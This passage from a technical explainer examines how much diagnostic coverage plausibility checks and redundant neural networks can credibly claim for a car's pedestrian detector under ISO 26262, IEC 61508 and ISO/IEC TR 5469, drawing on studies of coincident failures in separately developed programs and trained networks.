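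Splitting the errors into more modes helps only if each mode's share of the errors is stable. Suppose a plausibility check detects 95 per cent of the cases where a pedestrian's bounding box flickers on and off, but only 5 per cent of those where the box never appears. If flickering boxes make up 80 per cent of the network's dangerous errors in daylight and missing boxes make up the rest, the coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%. If the share of flickering boxes falls to 30 per cent at dusk, the coverage drops to 32 per cent. The shares also differ between hardware sensors, as they do for the range check in the previous section, but they do not usually change between daylight and dusk.

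Wrong predictions may also change with each software update. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different network even from the same data, because the algorithm may settle on a different solution. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole learned system after any retraining, since they cannot trace the effects of the change in detail. A coverage figure for wrong predictions would presumably no longer hold after retraining, whereas the rating for Galpat, a memory test, still applies when a manufacturer releases a new memory chip.

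### One checker, two sources of failure

The same check often catches some failures of both kinds. The detector's electronics in the earlier example have 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A plausibility check detects 99 per cent of them, and the team's fault-injection results support that figure. Suppose the network also makes a hazardous wrong prediction once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the check detects 60 per cent of those. This would be a very good network, because at twenty images a second it makes one hazardous error in 720 million images.

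The coverage for both sources together is

(0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.60 × 10⁻⁴) / (10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴) = (6.0099 × 10⁻⁵) / (1.001 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 60.04%.

For the earlier fleet of a million cars, the figures are these:

| Source | Dangerous failures per year | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 40 | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| Wrong predictions | 40,000 | 24,000 | 16,000 |
| Both | 40,040 | about 24,040 | about 16,000 |

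The 99 per cent coverage for the electronics barely affects the pooled coverage. If the check missed every hardware failure, the pooled coverage would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, to 59.94 per cent. A team that applied 99 per cent to both sources would expect to miss about 400 failures a year, but the real number is forty times as high.

The pooled coverage depends on how often the network errs relative to how often the electronics fail. If both rates were 10⁻⁷ per hour, the pooled coverage would be 79.5 per cent. If wrong predictions occurred at 10⁻⁸ per hour and the electronics still failed at 10⁻⁷, it would be 95.5 per cent, and the hardware rating would be a fair guide to the pooled figure. Assuming such a low error rate for a pedestrian detector would require exceptionally strong evidence.

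Even if the rating carried over, the team would not reach SIL 3. If the check detected 99 per cent of the wrong predictions, about 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour would remain, which is just outside the SIL 2 band. The check would have to detect about 99.9 per cent of them to get below the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Pooling the two sources also weakens the hardware claim. The pooled figure of 60.04 per cent only just clears the threshold for SIL 1 instead of the one for SIL 3, and the undetected rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour is too high for any SIL.

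The team should therefore enter the 99 per cent for the electronics and assess wrong predictions separately, with separate evidence. Tests that imitate hardware faults by randomly changing the network's weights, the numbers it has learned, belong with the evidence for the electronics. According to TR 5469, such tests can identify the parts of a network that are vulnerable to flipped bits, and deep networks have turned out not to be very vulnerable. These results concern the memory that stores the network, but the network misses the man in the dark coat even when its weights are intact.

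The team must also decide how to count wrong predictions. If the network misses a pedestrian for two seconds, it has made either forty wrong predictions or one long one. The braking function tolerates a faulty detector for 300 milliseconds, which is six images. If the team counts the whole miss as one error, a check that reacts to the thirtieth image is counted as having detected it, even though it reacted far too late to help.

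### AI in TR 5469 and the next IEC 61508

The current official texts give no coverage figure for wrong predictions. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing safety standards can deal with it. Developers can build and review class I technology under those standards. For class II, the standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. For class III, nobody knew of a sufficient set of methods when the document was published.

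Parts of a single component can fall into different classes. The program libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. One worked example in TR 5469 closely resembles the pedestrian detector: a deep network, with monitors around it, interprets a car's camera images. ISO and IEC put the network in class II and propose measures that are mostly about the data. For instance, two people label each image independently, and a third relabels a random tenth of the images. The example also lists "data set coverage" as an indicator, but this refers to the range of situations in the data and is unrelated to diagnostic coverage.

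A second scale, the usage level, describes what the technology does. Level A1 is for AI that can make automated decisions in a safety-related system, and A2 is for AI that has another role there, such as diagnostics. A network that only monitors another network could therefore be at level A2. ISO and IEC add that the assessment can change if the diagnostic is critical to safety. TR 5469 offers no sufficient methods for class III at either level.

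An annex to TR 5469 interprets the techniques in the software part of IEC 61508 for use with AI. Under fault detection, it suggests checking whether the inputs have drifted from the expected distribution, whether new kinds of objects have appeared and whether the rules of the surrounding world have changed. It also accepts probabilistic testing, for which the developer defines a target probability and a test set to measure it. However, the annex applies only to class I elements and attaches no coverage percentages to fault detection. The team can cite the annex as a reason to build a monitor but would need another source for the coverage percentage.

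The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring AI into the standard's scope. In the 2025 draft of Part 1, the IEC applies the standard to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft's scope clause has no such provision for class III. According to a note, the concept of a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class, including class III. This is consistent with keeping the two accounts separate in the example above, where the pedestrian detector's electronics can have a coverage figure and a SIL whatever the status of the network.

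The final wording may differ. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC still lists a clarification on AI and software technology classes among the changes. It says the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to external guidance. The IEC was less clear in the 2025 draft of the software part than in Part 1. It stated that the document applies to class I, then named classes II and III after a semicolon without a verb, so a reader cannot tell whether the document applies to them. The IEC registered the final text of that part for formal approval on 1 June 2026. A team with a class II network should compare the two clauses once both parts are published.

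Much will then depend on TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts. BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for it. One reason given there is that the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, so industries find it hard to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements for three uses: AI inside a safety-related function, conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI as a development tool. The pedestrian network belongs to the first use, and a conventional plausibility check around it could belong to the second. DIN describes Part 2 as guidance on the same matters.

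ISO and IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a project on 6 May 2024. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains application examples, closed on 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 as planned and the requirements in TS 22440 are not yet final, the standard will cover class II components only in combination with an unfinished document.

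## Plausibility checks

A plausibility check is usually the easiest monitor to add, because it needs neither a second network nor access to the internals of the network it monitors. It resembles different rows of the coverage tables in ISO 26262 depending on what it compares the output with.

### Four kinds of check

| Kind of check | Example for the pedestrian detector | Nearest row and rating | Fault that the row addresses |
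|---|---|---|---|
| Range limit | the box lies inside the image and the confidence is between 0 and 1 | sensor valid range, low | short circuit to ground or power, some open circuits |
| Physical law | the pedestrian is not five metres tall and does not float above the road | on-line monitoring, low | a part that behaves wrongly for the current operating state |
| Consistency over time | the box does not vanish for one image and come back | on-line monitoring, low | a part that does not change state when it should |
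| Independent signal | the radar measures a reflection at the same place | sensor rationality check, medium, or sensor correlation, high | drift, offset or a reading stuck within the valid range |

Some checks fit more than one row, as the limit on how fast a box may move did earlier.

The valid-range check works because engineers design sensors to use, as ISO describes it, only the middle part of their electrical range, for example 0.5 to 4.5 volts out of 5. A short circuit to ground pulls the reading down to 0 volts and a short circuit to the supply pushes it up to 5, so a reading near either end indicates an electrical fault. A network's output has no such margins, because the last step of the calculation typically maps every confidence to a value between 0 and 1, whether the prediction is right or wrong. A range check on the confidence therefore reacts only when a fault has corrupted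 the number.

ISO's example of a rationality check is a petrol engine. The car measures throttle position, intake manifold pressure and the mass of incoming air, converts each measurement into an air flow and compares the three results. This works because the same air passes all three sensors. ISO adds that using different sensors reduces the problem of systematic faults, which makes this row more attractive for a learned component than the other rows.

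A camera and a radar have a looser connection. If the network detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the radar should receive a reflection from that distance, but the reflection could equally come from a lamp post. The sensor correlation row fits even less well because it covers comparisons between two identical or similar sensors. Its nearest equivalent would be a second camera with a second network, which belongs with redundant networks.

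### Why a missed pedestrian passes

If the network misses the man in the dark coat from the moment he comes into view, it outputs an empty list of boxes. This list passes the range and physics checks because it is valid and breaks no physical law. It also passes the check for consistency over time because it matches the lists before it, which are empty because most stretches of road have nobody on them.

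A check over time helps only if the network has detected a pedestrian at some point. If the pedestrian's bounding box disappears for two images and then returns, the check can flag the gap as an error, since people do not vanish for a tenth of a second. If the box disappears for good, the check cannot distinguish an error from a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked van.

The rules in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) have a similar bias. One tests whether an increase in the belief that an object exists is justified from one time step to the next. This helps detect ghost objects, but not a pedestrian who drops out of the data, because the belief then decreases. Another rule assumes that pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are less than 2 metres wide and long and move slower than 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per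 hour). At twenty images a second, a pedestrian's box could shift by almost a metre between images and stay within that speed limit. The rule can also raise false alarms when one object hides part of another. For example, a fast car with only its corner visible may look like an impossibly fast pedestrian.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) provides the logic behind this bias. It proposes that engineers write a partial specification of a pedestrian when they cannot write a complete one. A necessary condition holds for every pedestrian, and the paper's example is being less than eight feet (2.4 metres) tall. A check can use this condition to reject a box around something ten feet tall, but not to find a missing pedestrian, because most things under eight feet tall are not pedestrians.

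To find a pedestrian, the check would need a sufficient condition, one that only pedestrians meet. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. A program that tests for this has to recognise legs and arms, which are as hard to specify as a pedestrian. It would also miss a person in a wheelchair.

Plausibility checks can also use invariants, which are changes to the input that should leave the answer the same. For example, moving the image one pixel to the right should not make a pedestrian disappear. A monitor could run the network on both the original and shifted images and compare the answers, which would take about twice the computation. This might reveal a miss that depends on some small detail of the image, but if the network overlooks the pedestrian in both versions, the answers agree and the monitor does not detect the miss.

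Salay and Czarnecki used these ideas to assess the six error-detection methods that the software part of ISO 26262 listed at the time. They concluded that machine learning does not affect range checks or control-flow monitoring, which checks the order in which a program runs its steps. Plausibility checks, detection of data errors and external monitors depend on a partial specification and work only within its scope. The sixth method, diverse software design, still applies, with diversity in the models and the training data.

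The assessment is from 2018, before ISO and IEC had published their documents on AI and functional safety, but its conclusion about plausibility checks still fits the pedestrian detector. It concerns the tables in the software part of ISO 26262, which give each method a degree of recommendation for each ASIL but no coverage percentage. A team that adds a plausibility check can cite it as a recommended method, but these tables don't provide a coverage figure to enter in the worksheet.

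### Coverage across four failure modes

ISO's weighted average shows how much the missed pedestrians matter. The following table uses invented numbers for a detector that labels cyclists as well as pedestrians, so it can assign the wrong class, and for plausibility checks that include a comparison with radar.

| Failure mode | Share of dangerous failures | Share that the checks detect | Contribution to coverage |
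|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| False object | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Wrong position | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Wrong class | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| All | 100% | | 36% |

The resulting diagnostic coverage is 36 per cent, well below the threshold for even a low rating. In the earlier fleet, with 40,000 hazardous wrong predictions a year, the checks would miss 25,600.

Even if checks on the existing boxes caught every false object, wrong position and wrong class, coverage would be only 55 per cent. To reach 60 per cent coverage, the checks would also have to catch 20 per cent of the missed objects. Reaching 90 per cent would require catching 80 per cent of them, and reaching 99 per cent would require catching 98 per cent.

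The result also depends on the safety goal. If the goal is that the car shall not fail to brake for a pedestrian, a false object is harmless with respect to that goal, since it only makes the car brake unnecessarily. The team then has to exclude false objects and divide the remaining 24 percentage points by the other 80 per cent of failures, which gives a coverage of 30 per cent. If the goal is that the car shall not brake without cause, false objects are dangerous, and the same checks achieve much higher coverage.

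According to ISO 26262's worked example, engineers can assume an equal distribution of failure modes if they cannot argue for a particular one. Assigning 25 per cent to each mode raises the coverage from 36 to 45 per cent, although neither the network nor the checks have changed. Equal shares may be a tolerable assumption for the ways a resistor can fail. For a detector, the team could use a labelled test set to find out whether missed objects dominate, so it has little justification for assuming that they do not.

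Practitioners find such information hard to obtain. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on critical machine-learning applications, mostly for cars and telecommunications. Four said they could treat the model only as a black box, so they had no insight into how it fails. One blamed a supplier that would not reveal the details. A team can still count missed and false boxes without seeing inside the network, but it would struggle to predict how the shares change at dusk or after an update.

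### Measured detection rates

To replace the invented percentages, a team would need to know the share of real errors that a check catches and the share of correct outputs it rejects. The coverage formula includes only the first, so a check that rejected every output would have 100 per cent coverage. This omission matters little for a memory test, which compares each cell with a known value and so rarely rejects a healthy one. But the designer of a perception check can usually catch more errors by accepting more false alarms, so the omission matters a great deal there.

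Published results on this are scarce and inconsistent. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys monitors for perception and finds that current research allows no definitive conclusions about how well they work. Evaluation methods differ and results conflict. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, several methods that had looked good in their original papers gave unsatisfactory results. The comparison also suggested that methods that use application-specific knowledge, which resemble plausibility checks, raise more false alarms than others.

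*TRIM* (2026) reports figures in the form that a coverage claim needs. It describes a monitor for networks that detect objects in three dimensions. The monitor follows statistics of the network's internal signals over several images, so it resembles a consistency check only in looking back over time. For its strongest version, and for all versions tested in the last row, the results are these:

| Share of errors caught | False-alarm rate |
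|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | 92 to 95% |

An alarm that went off at random in 92 per cent of cases would catch about 92 per cent of the errors, so at the coverage required for a high rating, this monitor is only slightly better than chance. At the coverage required for a medium rating, it rejects almost two thirds of the sound outputs. If each image counts as one case, the braking system would receive about 13 false alarms a second, and drivers would not accept a car that braked at each one.

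In the same experiments, checking consistency over time lowered the false-alarm rate by only a few percentage points. When the monitor had to catch 80 per cent of errors, using several images instead of one lowered the rate from 53.5 to 50.2 per cent. In a different configuration that had to catch 95 per cent, extending the window from one image to eight lowered it from 82.6 to 77.4 per cent.

A physics-based check did better on a narrower task. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, tested the heading of vehicles that a network had detected in radar data. Their program rotates the predicted box in one-degree steps, up to ten degrees either way. At each position, it calculates the reflections the radar should receive from the visible sides and the wheels, and compares them with the measured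 ones. It then keeps the heading that fits best.

On 1,192 test frames, the share with a heading error of at least five degrees fell from 23.7 to 15.9 per cent, or from about 280 frames to about 190. This improvement of a third is not a diagnostic coverage of 33 per cent, because the program corrects headings without raising alarms and the figure is a net result that includes any frames it made worse. The data come from a single test vehicle, recorded indoors with a stationary radar.

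Engert and colleagues also started the program from the true heading, on the larger set of frames they had used to tune it. The program should have left the box unchanged, but it turned the box by 3.35 degrees on average. The network's average error on the test frames was 3.50 degrees. Used as an alarm for errors of a few degrees, the program would therefore reject many correct headings. It also uses the same radar data as the network, so a faulty radar could cause errors in both, and it has no box to test when the network misses a vehicle.

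*Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) describes a check meant to reduce false positives, which are detections of objects that are not there. The check compares proposed objects with data from other sensors, using four functions that each score how well an object fits one piece of prior knowledge. Reducing false positives raises the detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, but does not help find pedestrians the detector missed.

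A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is easy to mistake for its coverage. Suppose a network makes 1,000 dangerous errors in a test and a check raises 100 alarms, 95 of them correct. The check's precision is 95 per cent, but its coverage is 9.5 per cent because the IEC definition divides detected dangerous failures by all dangerous failures, not by alarms.

Coverage can also be much higher than precision. If one image in 100 contains an error and the monitor in *TRIM* catches half of these errors, 10,000 images produce 50 correct alarms and about 2,370 false ones. Coverage is then 50 per cent and precision is 2 per cent. When a study gives only one percentage for "detection", a team should check the denominator before using the figure.

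False alarms can also add dangerous failures. If the system deletes every box that the check flags as implausible, a false alarm on a real pedestrian makes the system miss that pedestrian. One practitioner interviewed by Heyn and colleagues reported that the system recognises a smaller share of real objects when each detection has to pass a second check. The team can avoid this by keeping the rejected box and slowing the car as a precaution, but then the braking system has to tolerate the false alarms.

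### A narrow check that could earn a rating

A coverage claim is easiest to justify when the output is a single quantity with a known physical limit and an independent sensor measures the same quantity. Suppose the network has already detected a pedestrian and also estimates the distance. If the car drives at 50 kilometres per hour and the pedestrian runs towards it at 10 metres per second, the distance shrinks by about 1.2 metres between two images. Any larger jump is an error. A radar with its own antenna, processor and power supply also measures the distance, and darkness or a dark coat hardly affects it.

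This check closely resembles ISO's engine example, because a simple model connects the two measurements. The distance estimate can be too long by a constant amount, freeze at one value or oscillate, and these errors also resemble the typical sensor failures that ISO lists. The team can take the radar's tolerance from a data sheet but has to determine the normal error of the network's estimate by testing.

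The sensor rationality check row, which has a medium rating, fits because a camera and a radar measure different properties. For hardware failures that make the distance drift, jump or freeze, the team could reasonably start from 90 per cent and support the figure by fault injection. For wrong predictions of the distance, 90 per cent is only a target for a test, because the table was written for failing sensors. In both cases, the claim covers pedestrians whom the network has detected and the radar has measured.

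Even if a test confirmed the 90 per cent for wrong predictions, raising the detection of wrong positions in the invented example from 80 to 90 per cent would increase total coverage only from 36 to 38 per cent. To do better, the team would have to make the radar also raise an alarm whenever it measures something in the car's path where the network has no box. If this caught half of the missed objects, total coverage would rise to 58 per cent, just short of a low rating.

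Many harmless things reflect radar waves. Ferreira and colleagues describe the same problem with lasers, where the signal alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from another moving object, and a car that stopped for everything it sensed would be too cautious to use. They suggest tailoring monitors to the situations in which an error is dangerous, which they say nobody has yet explored for machine learning. The braking team could, for example, ignore reflections outside the car's path and beyond its stopping distance. This would remove many false alarms, but not those from a metal plate or an empty carton on the road ahead.

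On a fenced factory lane, where nothing should be in the way, any radar reflection is a good reason to stop. The radar does not have to recognise a pedestrian, so the vehicle can stop for one even if the network has not detected them.

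## Comparing or voting between redundant networks

A second network looks for pedestrians just as the first one does, whereas a radar reflection may come from a pedestrian or a lamp post. If the first network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat and the second finds him, comparing their lists of bounding boxes reveals the error. Redundant networks also resemble the comparator, majority voter, software diversified redundancy and input comparison, all of which ISO 26262 rates high in its coverage tables.

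Those ratings depend on the redundant units not failing together. The IEC describes the comparator as a means of detecting "non-simultaneous" failures in independent units. A majority voter masks a failure in one of at least three channels, so at least two others must be working. Software diversified redundancy needs good diversification because common-mode failures reduce its coverage. Hardware engineers can make joint failures much less likely by using separate chips, clocks and power supplies. The team has to find out whether training two networks separately similarly reduces the chance that both make wrong predictions at the same time.

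### The coverage of a comparator

Suppose network A controls the brakes and network B is there only for comparison. The comparator detects an error by A unless B makes a coincident error, which is an error on the same image that the comparison cannot tell apart from A's. Its coverage is therefore

DC = 1 − P(B makes a coincident error, given that A errs).

If networks A and B each miss the pedestrian in 1 per cent of the images that contain one, and their misses are independent, B detects the pedestrian in 99 per cent of the images where A misses it. The coverage is therefore 99 per cent. It matches the table's high rating only by coincidence, because it depends on B's error rate. If B missed the pedestrian in 5 per cent of the images, the coverage would be 95 per cent.

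If B shares 30 per cent of A's errors, coverage falls to 70 per cent, even though B still errs on only 1 per cent of images overall. Of the earlier fleet's 40,000 hazardous wrong predictions a year, the comparator would miss 12,000, compared with 400 if the two networks' errors were independent.

The team can't infer the coverage from the number of alarms either. Two independent networks disagree on 1.98 per cent of the images with a pedestrian, and two networks with 30 per cent overlap disagree on 1.4 per cent, so the worse comparator would seem to run more smoothly in a road test. Both figures are also high for a braking system. At twenty images a second, networks that disagree on 1.98 per cent of images do so about every two and a half seconds while a pedestrian is in view, and A is right half the time. The team would probably have to compare the networks over several images, but only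 six arrive within the 300 milliseconds.

Whether two errors coincide also depends on the kind of error. If both networks miss a pedestrian, he is absent from both outputs, so they always agree on him. If both misjudge his distance, one estimate may be three metres too long and the other two metres too short, and the comparator detects the difference. But even two networks that work correctly almost never draw exactly the same box, so the comparison needs a tolerance. With a tolerance of one metre, it cannot detect two wrong distances that lie within a metre of each other.

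Identical copies are the limiting case. As with lockstep, running the same network on two separate chips catches nearly all hardware failures that affect only one of them, but for wrong predictions the probability of a coincident error is 1 and the coverage is zero. With the earlier rates of 10⁻⁷ hardware failures and 10⁻⁴ wrong predictions per hour, the coverage for both together is

(0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0 × 10⁻⁴) / (1.001 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.1%.

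Yet this design fits the comparator row perfectly, and the 99 per cent is a reasonable claim for the electronics.

A comparator also doesn't show which of the two networks is wrong, so the system needs a safe reaction to any disagreement. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two early systems with such a reaction. In the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, two programs run on different microprocessors. If their outputs differ by more than a threshold for a set time, the system disconnects and the crew can land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling in the Gothenburg area and switched the signals to red if the results differed. A car in fast traffic has no reaction quite as harmless as these.

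### A vote between three networks

A third network lets the system carry on after a disagreement. With a two-out-of-three vote, the car brakes if at least two networks find a pedestrian. A's miss does no harm if B and C both find him. ISO counts failures that a mechanism controls as well as those it detects, so the coverage is

DC = 1 − P(B or C makes a coincident error, given that A errs).

With independent errors at 1 per cent each, this is 0.99² or 98.01 per cent, slightly less than for the simple comparator. The vote has a weakness that the comparator lacks, because two networks that miss the pedestrian outvote the one that finds him. The team could instead treat any disagreement among the three as an alarm. The results depend on how the overlaps fall:

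| Errors of the three networks | Two networks, alarm on disagreement | Three networks, majority decides | Three networks, alarm on any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent, 1% each | 99% | 98.01% | 99.99% |
| B and C share the same 30% of A's errors | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B and C each share 30%, independently of each other | 70% | 49% | 91% |

If all three networks fail on the same images, the third adds nothing. If the images on which B fails with A differ from those on which C fails with A, a majority vote does worse than a simple comparison. An alarm on any disagreement does much better but raises more false alarms.

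The comparison with a pair also holds for conventional software. Bishop calculates in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that a pair which goes to a safe state on disagreement is up to three times less likely to be unsafe than a voting triple. The triple's advantage is availability, which diagnostic coverage does not measure.

### Hard inputs

Software engineers studied coincident errors long before anyone compared neural networks. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the results. The method originally relied on the assumption that programs from separate teams fail independently.

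Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this assumption is usually false. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the versions that programmers might write which fail on x. One can think of θ as the difficulty of the input. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both versions fail on a particular x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, it is

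P(both fail) = p² + σ²,

where p is the average of θ, which is also the failure probability of a typical version, and σ² is its variance. Dividing by p gives the probability that the second version fails if the first has failed. If every joint failure escapes the comparison, the coverage of a comparator is

DC = 1 − p − σ²/p.

Only if all inputs are equally difficult does σ² vanish and leave the figure for independent errors.

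Suppose one image in thirty is hard, and any network a team might train has a 30 per cent chance of missing the pedestrian in a hard image and no chance in the others. Each network then misses the pedestrian in 1 per cent of all images. But if the first network misses, the image must be hard, so the second has a 30 per cent chance of missing too. Comparing the two networks therefore gives 70 per cent coverage of the first network's misses, even if the two development teams had no contact.

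Milder differences in difficulty between inputs also reduce the benefit of redundancy. In an example by Eckhardt and Lee, all versions are right on about 99 per cent of the inputs, and no more than a tenth of the versions fail on any one input. A typical version fails on two inputs in 10,000. For a comparator with two such versions, their figures imply a coverage of about 97 per cent, where independence would give 99.98 per cent. A majority vote among five versions reduces the failure probability about a hundredfold, where independence would give a factor of more than 100,000. To get below one failure in a billion inputs, the designer would need seventeen versions instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

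Voting can even make an error more likely on some images. If 60 per cent of all possible networks would miss a man in a dark coat at dusk, a randomly chosen network misses him with a probability of 60 per cent. A majority vote misses him with a probability of 65 per cent among three such networks and 68 per cent among five, and the probability keeps rising as more networks are added. Voting may still perform better than a single network on average, because it removes scattered errors on easier images.

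The theory also offers a way out. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function. The joint failure probability becomes

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. A thermal camera might have this effect for the braking team, because a dark coat hardly affects it but a hot wall behind the pedestrian does. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate diversity for some systems in which one working version is enough. For two-out-of-three systems, they found no simple rule that does not depend on constraints nobody can verify in practice.

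### Experiments with separately written programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. In 1984, the researchers ran all the programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

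Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect about 126 such inputs if the programs failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The results also contain enough detail to calculate what a comparator would have achieved, if one assumes that two failing programs always agree. Version 8 failed 323 times. Its coverage would have depended on its partner:

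| Program that checks version 8 | Failures in common | Coverage of version 8's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 323 | 0% |
| Version 26 | 110 | 66% |
| Version 25 | 94 | 71% |
| Version 22 | 36 | 89% |
| Version 24 | 0 | 100% |

All five partners came from the other university. Version 22 was the least reliable program in the experiment, but it would still have been a better partner than version 20, which failed about a tenth as often. Coverage also depends on which program checks which. If version 8 checked version 20, which failed 936 times, the coverage would be 65 per cent instead of zero. The true figures could be higher, because Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, so two programs counted as failing together may have got different results wrong. Even so, a single rating for "comparison with a separately written program" would have been of little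 use here.

Some of the shared faults came from shared misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Other programmers checked only one of the two cases in which three points lie on a line, which are when the angle between them is zero and when it is 180 degrees. The researchers did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment.

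Critics objected that students are not professional developers. Bishop says the task may also be close to a worst case, because its specification joins many conditions with "or", which can hide errors in two programs until the same input exposes both. Other experiments had somewhat better results, but none that he reviews justifies assuming that programs fail independently. In a NASA experiment with twenty programs for inertial guidance, a vote among three failed only a quarter as often as a single program did on average. For an automatic flight controller, voting reduced failures by a factor of about 13. In a project on reactor protection, some pairs of faults coincided less often than independent ones would, because one program erred only by outputting a one and the other only by outputting a zero.

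The braking team could try to use such a bias. If network A tends to miss pedestrians and network B tends to report people who aren't there, B will rarely share A's misses. The comparator would have high coverage for missed pedestrians, but it would also raise more false alarms.

AI coding agents have since made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems with 23 underlying models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases. On a million further cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failures, and in 87 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same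 inputs.

Most of the shared failures had one cause. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary for a flat triangle. Changing the model, the agent system and the programming language did not prevent the mistake.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The average fell partly because one bad program accounts for more than half of the individual failures, and any two good programs outvote it. The vote never failed in 11,844 groups, but 10,296 of these contain at least two of the 27 programs that never failed, so they could not have failed anyway. Voting protected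 well against one unusually bad version but only weakly against the mistake that many versions shared.

### Overlap between trained networks

Programs fail together because their programmers misunderstand the same things. Neural networks can also fail together if they learn from similar images with similar labels. If labellers are told to skip pedestrians who are more than half hidden, any network trained on those labels is likely to overlook such pedestrians.

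In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how much the errors of separately trained networks overlap. They used small image classifiers and two standard image datasets, handwritten letters from EMNIST and photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories from CIFAR10. They varied the training data, the architecture and the method for choosing random starting weights.

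They report the correlation ρ between the errors of two networks, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the networks always err on the same images. If both have the same error rate p, the probability that both err is p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p and subtracting the result from 1 gives the coverage of a comparator that misses every joint error:

DC = (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

The last column of this table applies the formula to their results:

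| Networks | Correlation of errors | Average accuracy | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same data, architecture and type of starting weights | 0.71 | 91.2% | 26% |
| Letters, all three different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 38% |
| Photographs, same data, architecture and type of starting weights | 0.73 | 72.3% | 20% |
| Photographs, all three different | 0.65 | 66.3% | 23% |
| Digits in 3D, each network with its own viewing angle | 0.24 | about 75% | 57% |

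None of these reaches the 60 per cent needed for a low rating. Changing the architecture or the type of starting weights made almost no difference. Using separate training data lowered the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the second row. Changing the viewing angle had by far the largest effect. This simulates using a different sensor, since each network received a flat picture of the same three-dimensional digit from a different side.

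The implied coverages are probably underestimates for these tasks, because Gottschalk and colleagues counted all cases where both networks were wrong, including those where their answers differed. If one network reads a "q" as a "g" and the other reads it as an "a", a comparator detects the mismatch. Coverage of missed pedestrians isn't underestimated in this way, because two networks that miss the same pedestrian give the same wrong answer.

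By the formula, 99 per cent coverage requires a correlation of at most 0.01, no matter how rarely the networks err. The limit is 0.1 for 90 per cent coverage and 0.4 for 60 per cent. The small networks of 2021 made far more errors than a current pedestrian detector would, but better accuracy does not by itself reduce the overlap between networks' errors. By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, it could even increase the overlap, because the errors that remain after long training are likely to be on the hardest images.

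The correlation also depended on how confident the networks were. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the combined uncertainty of the two networks. In the most confident group, the correlation was close to 1 even with different data, architectures and starting weights. In the least confident group, it was about 0.25. A comparator would therefore be most useful on images where the networks already have high uncertainty, and nearly useless for errors that both make with confidence.

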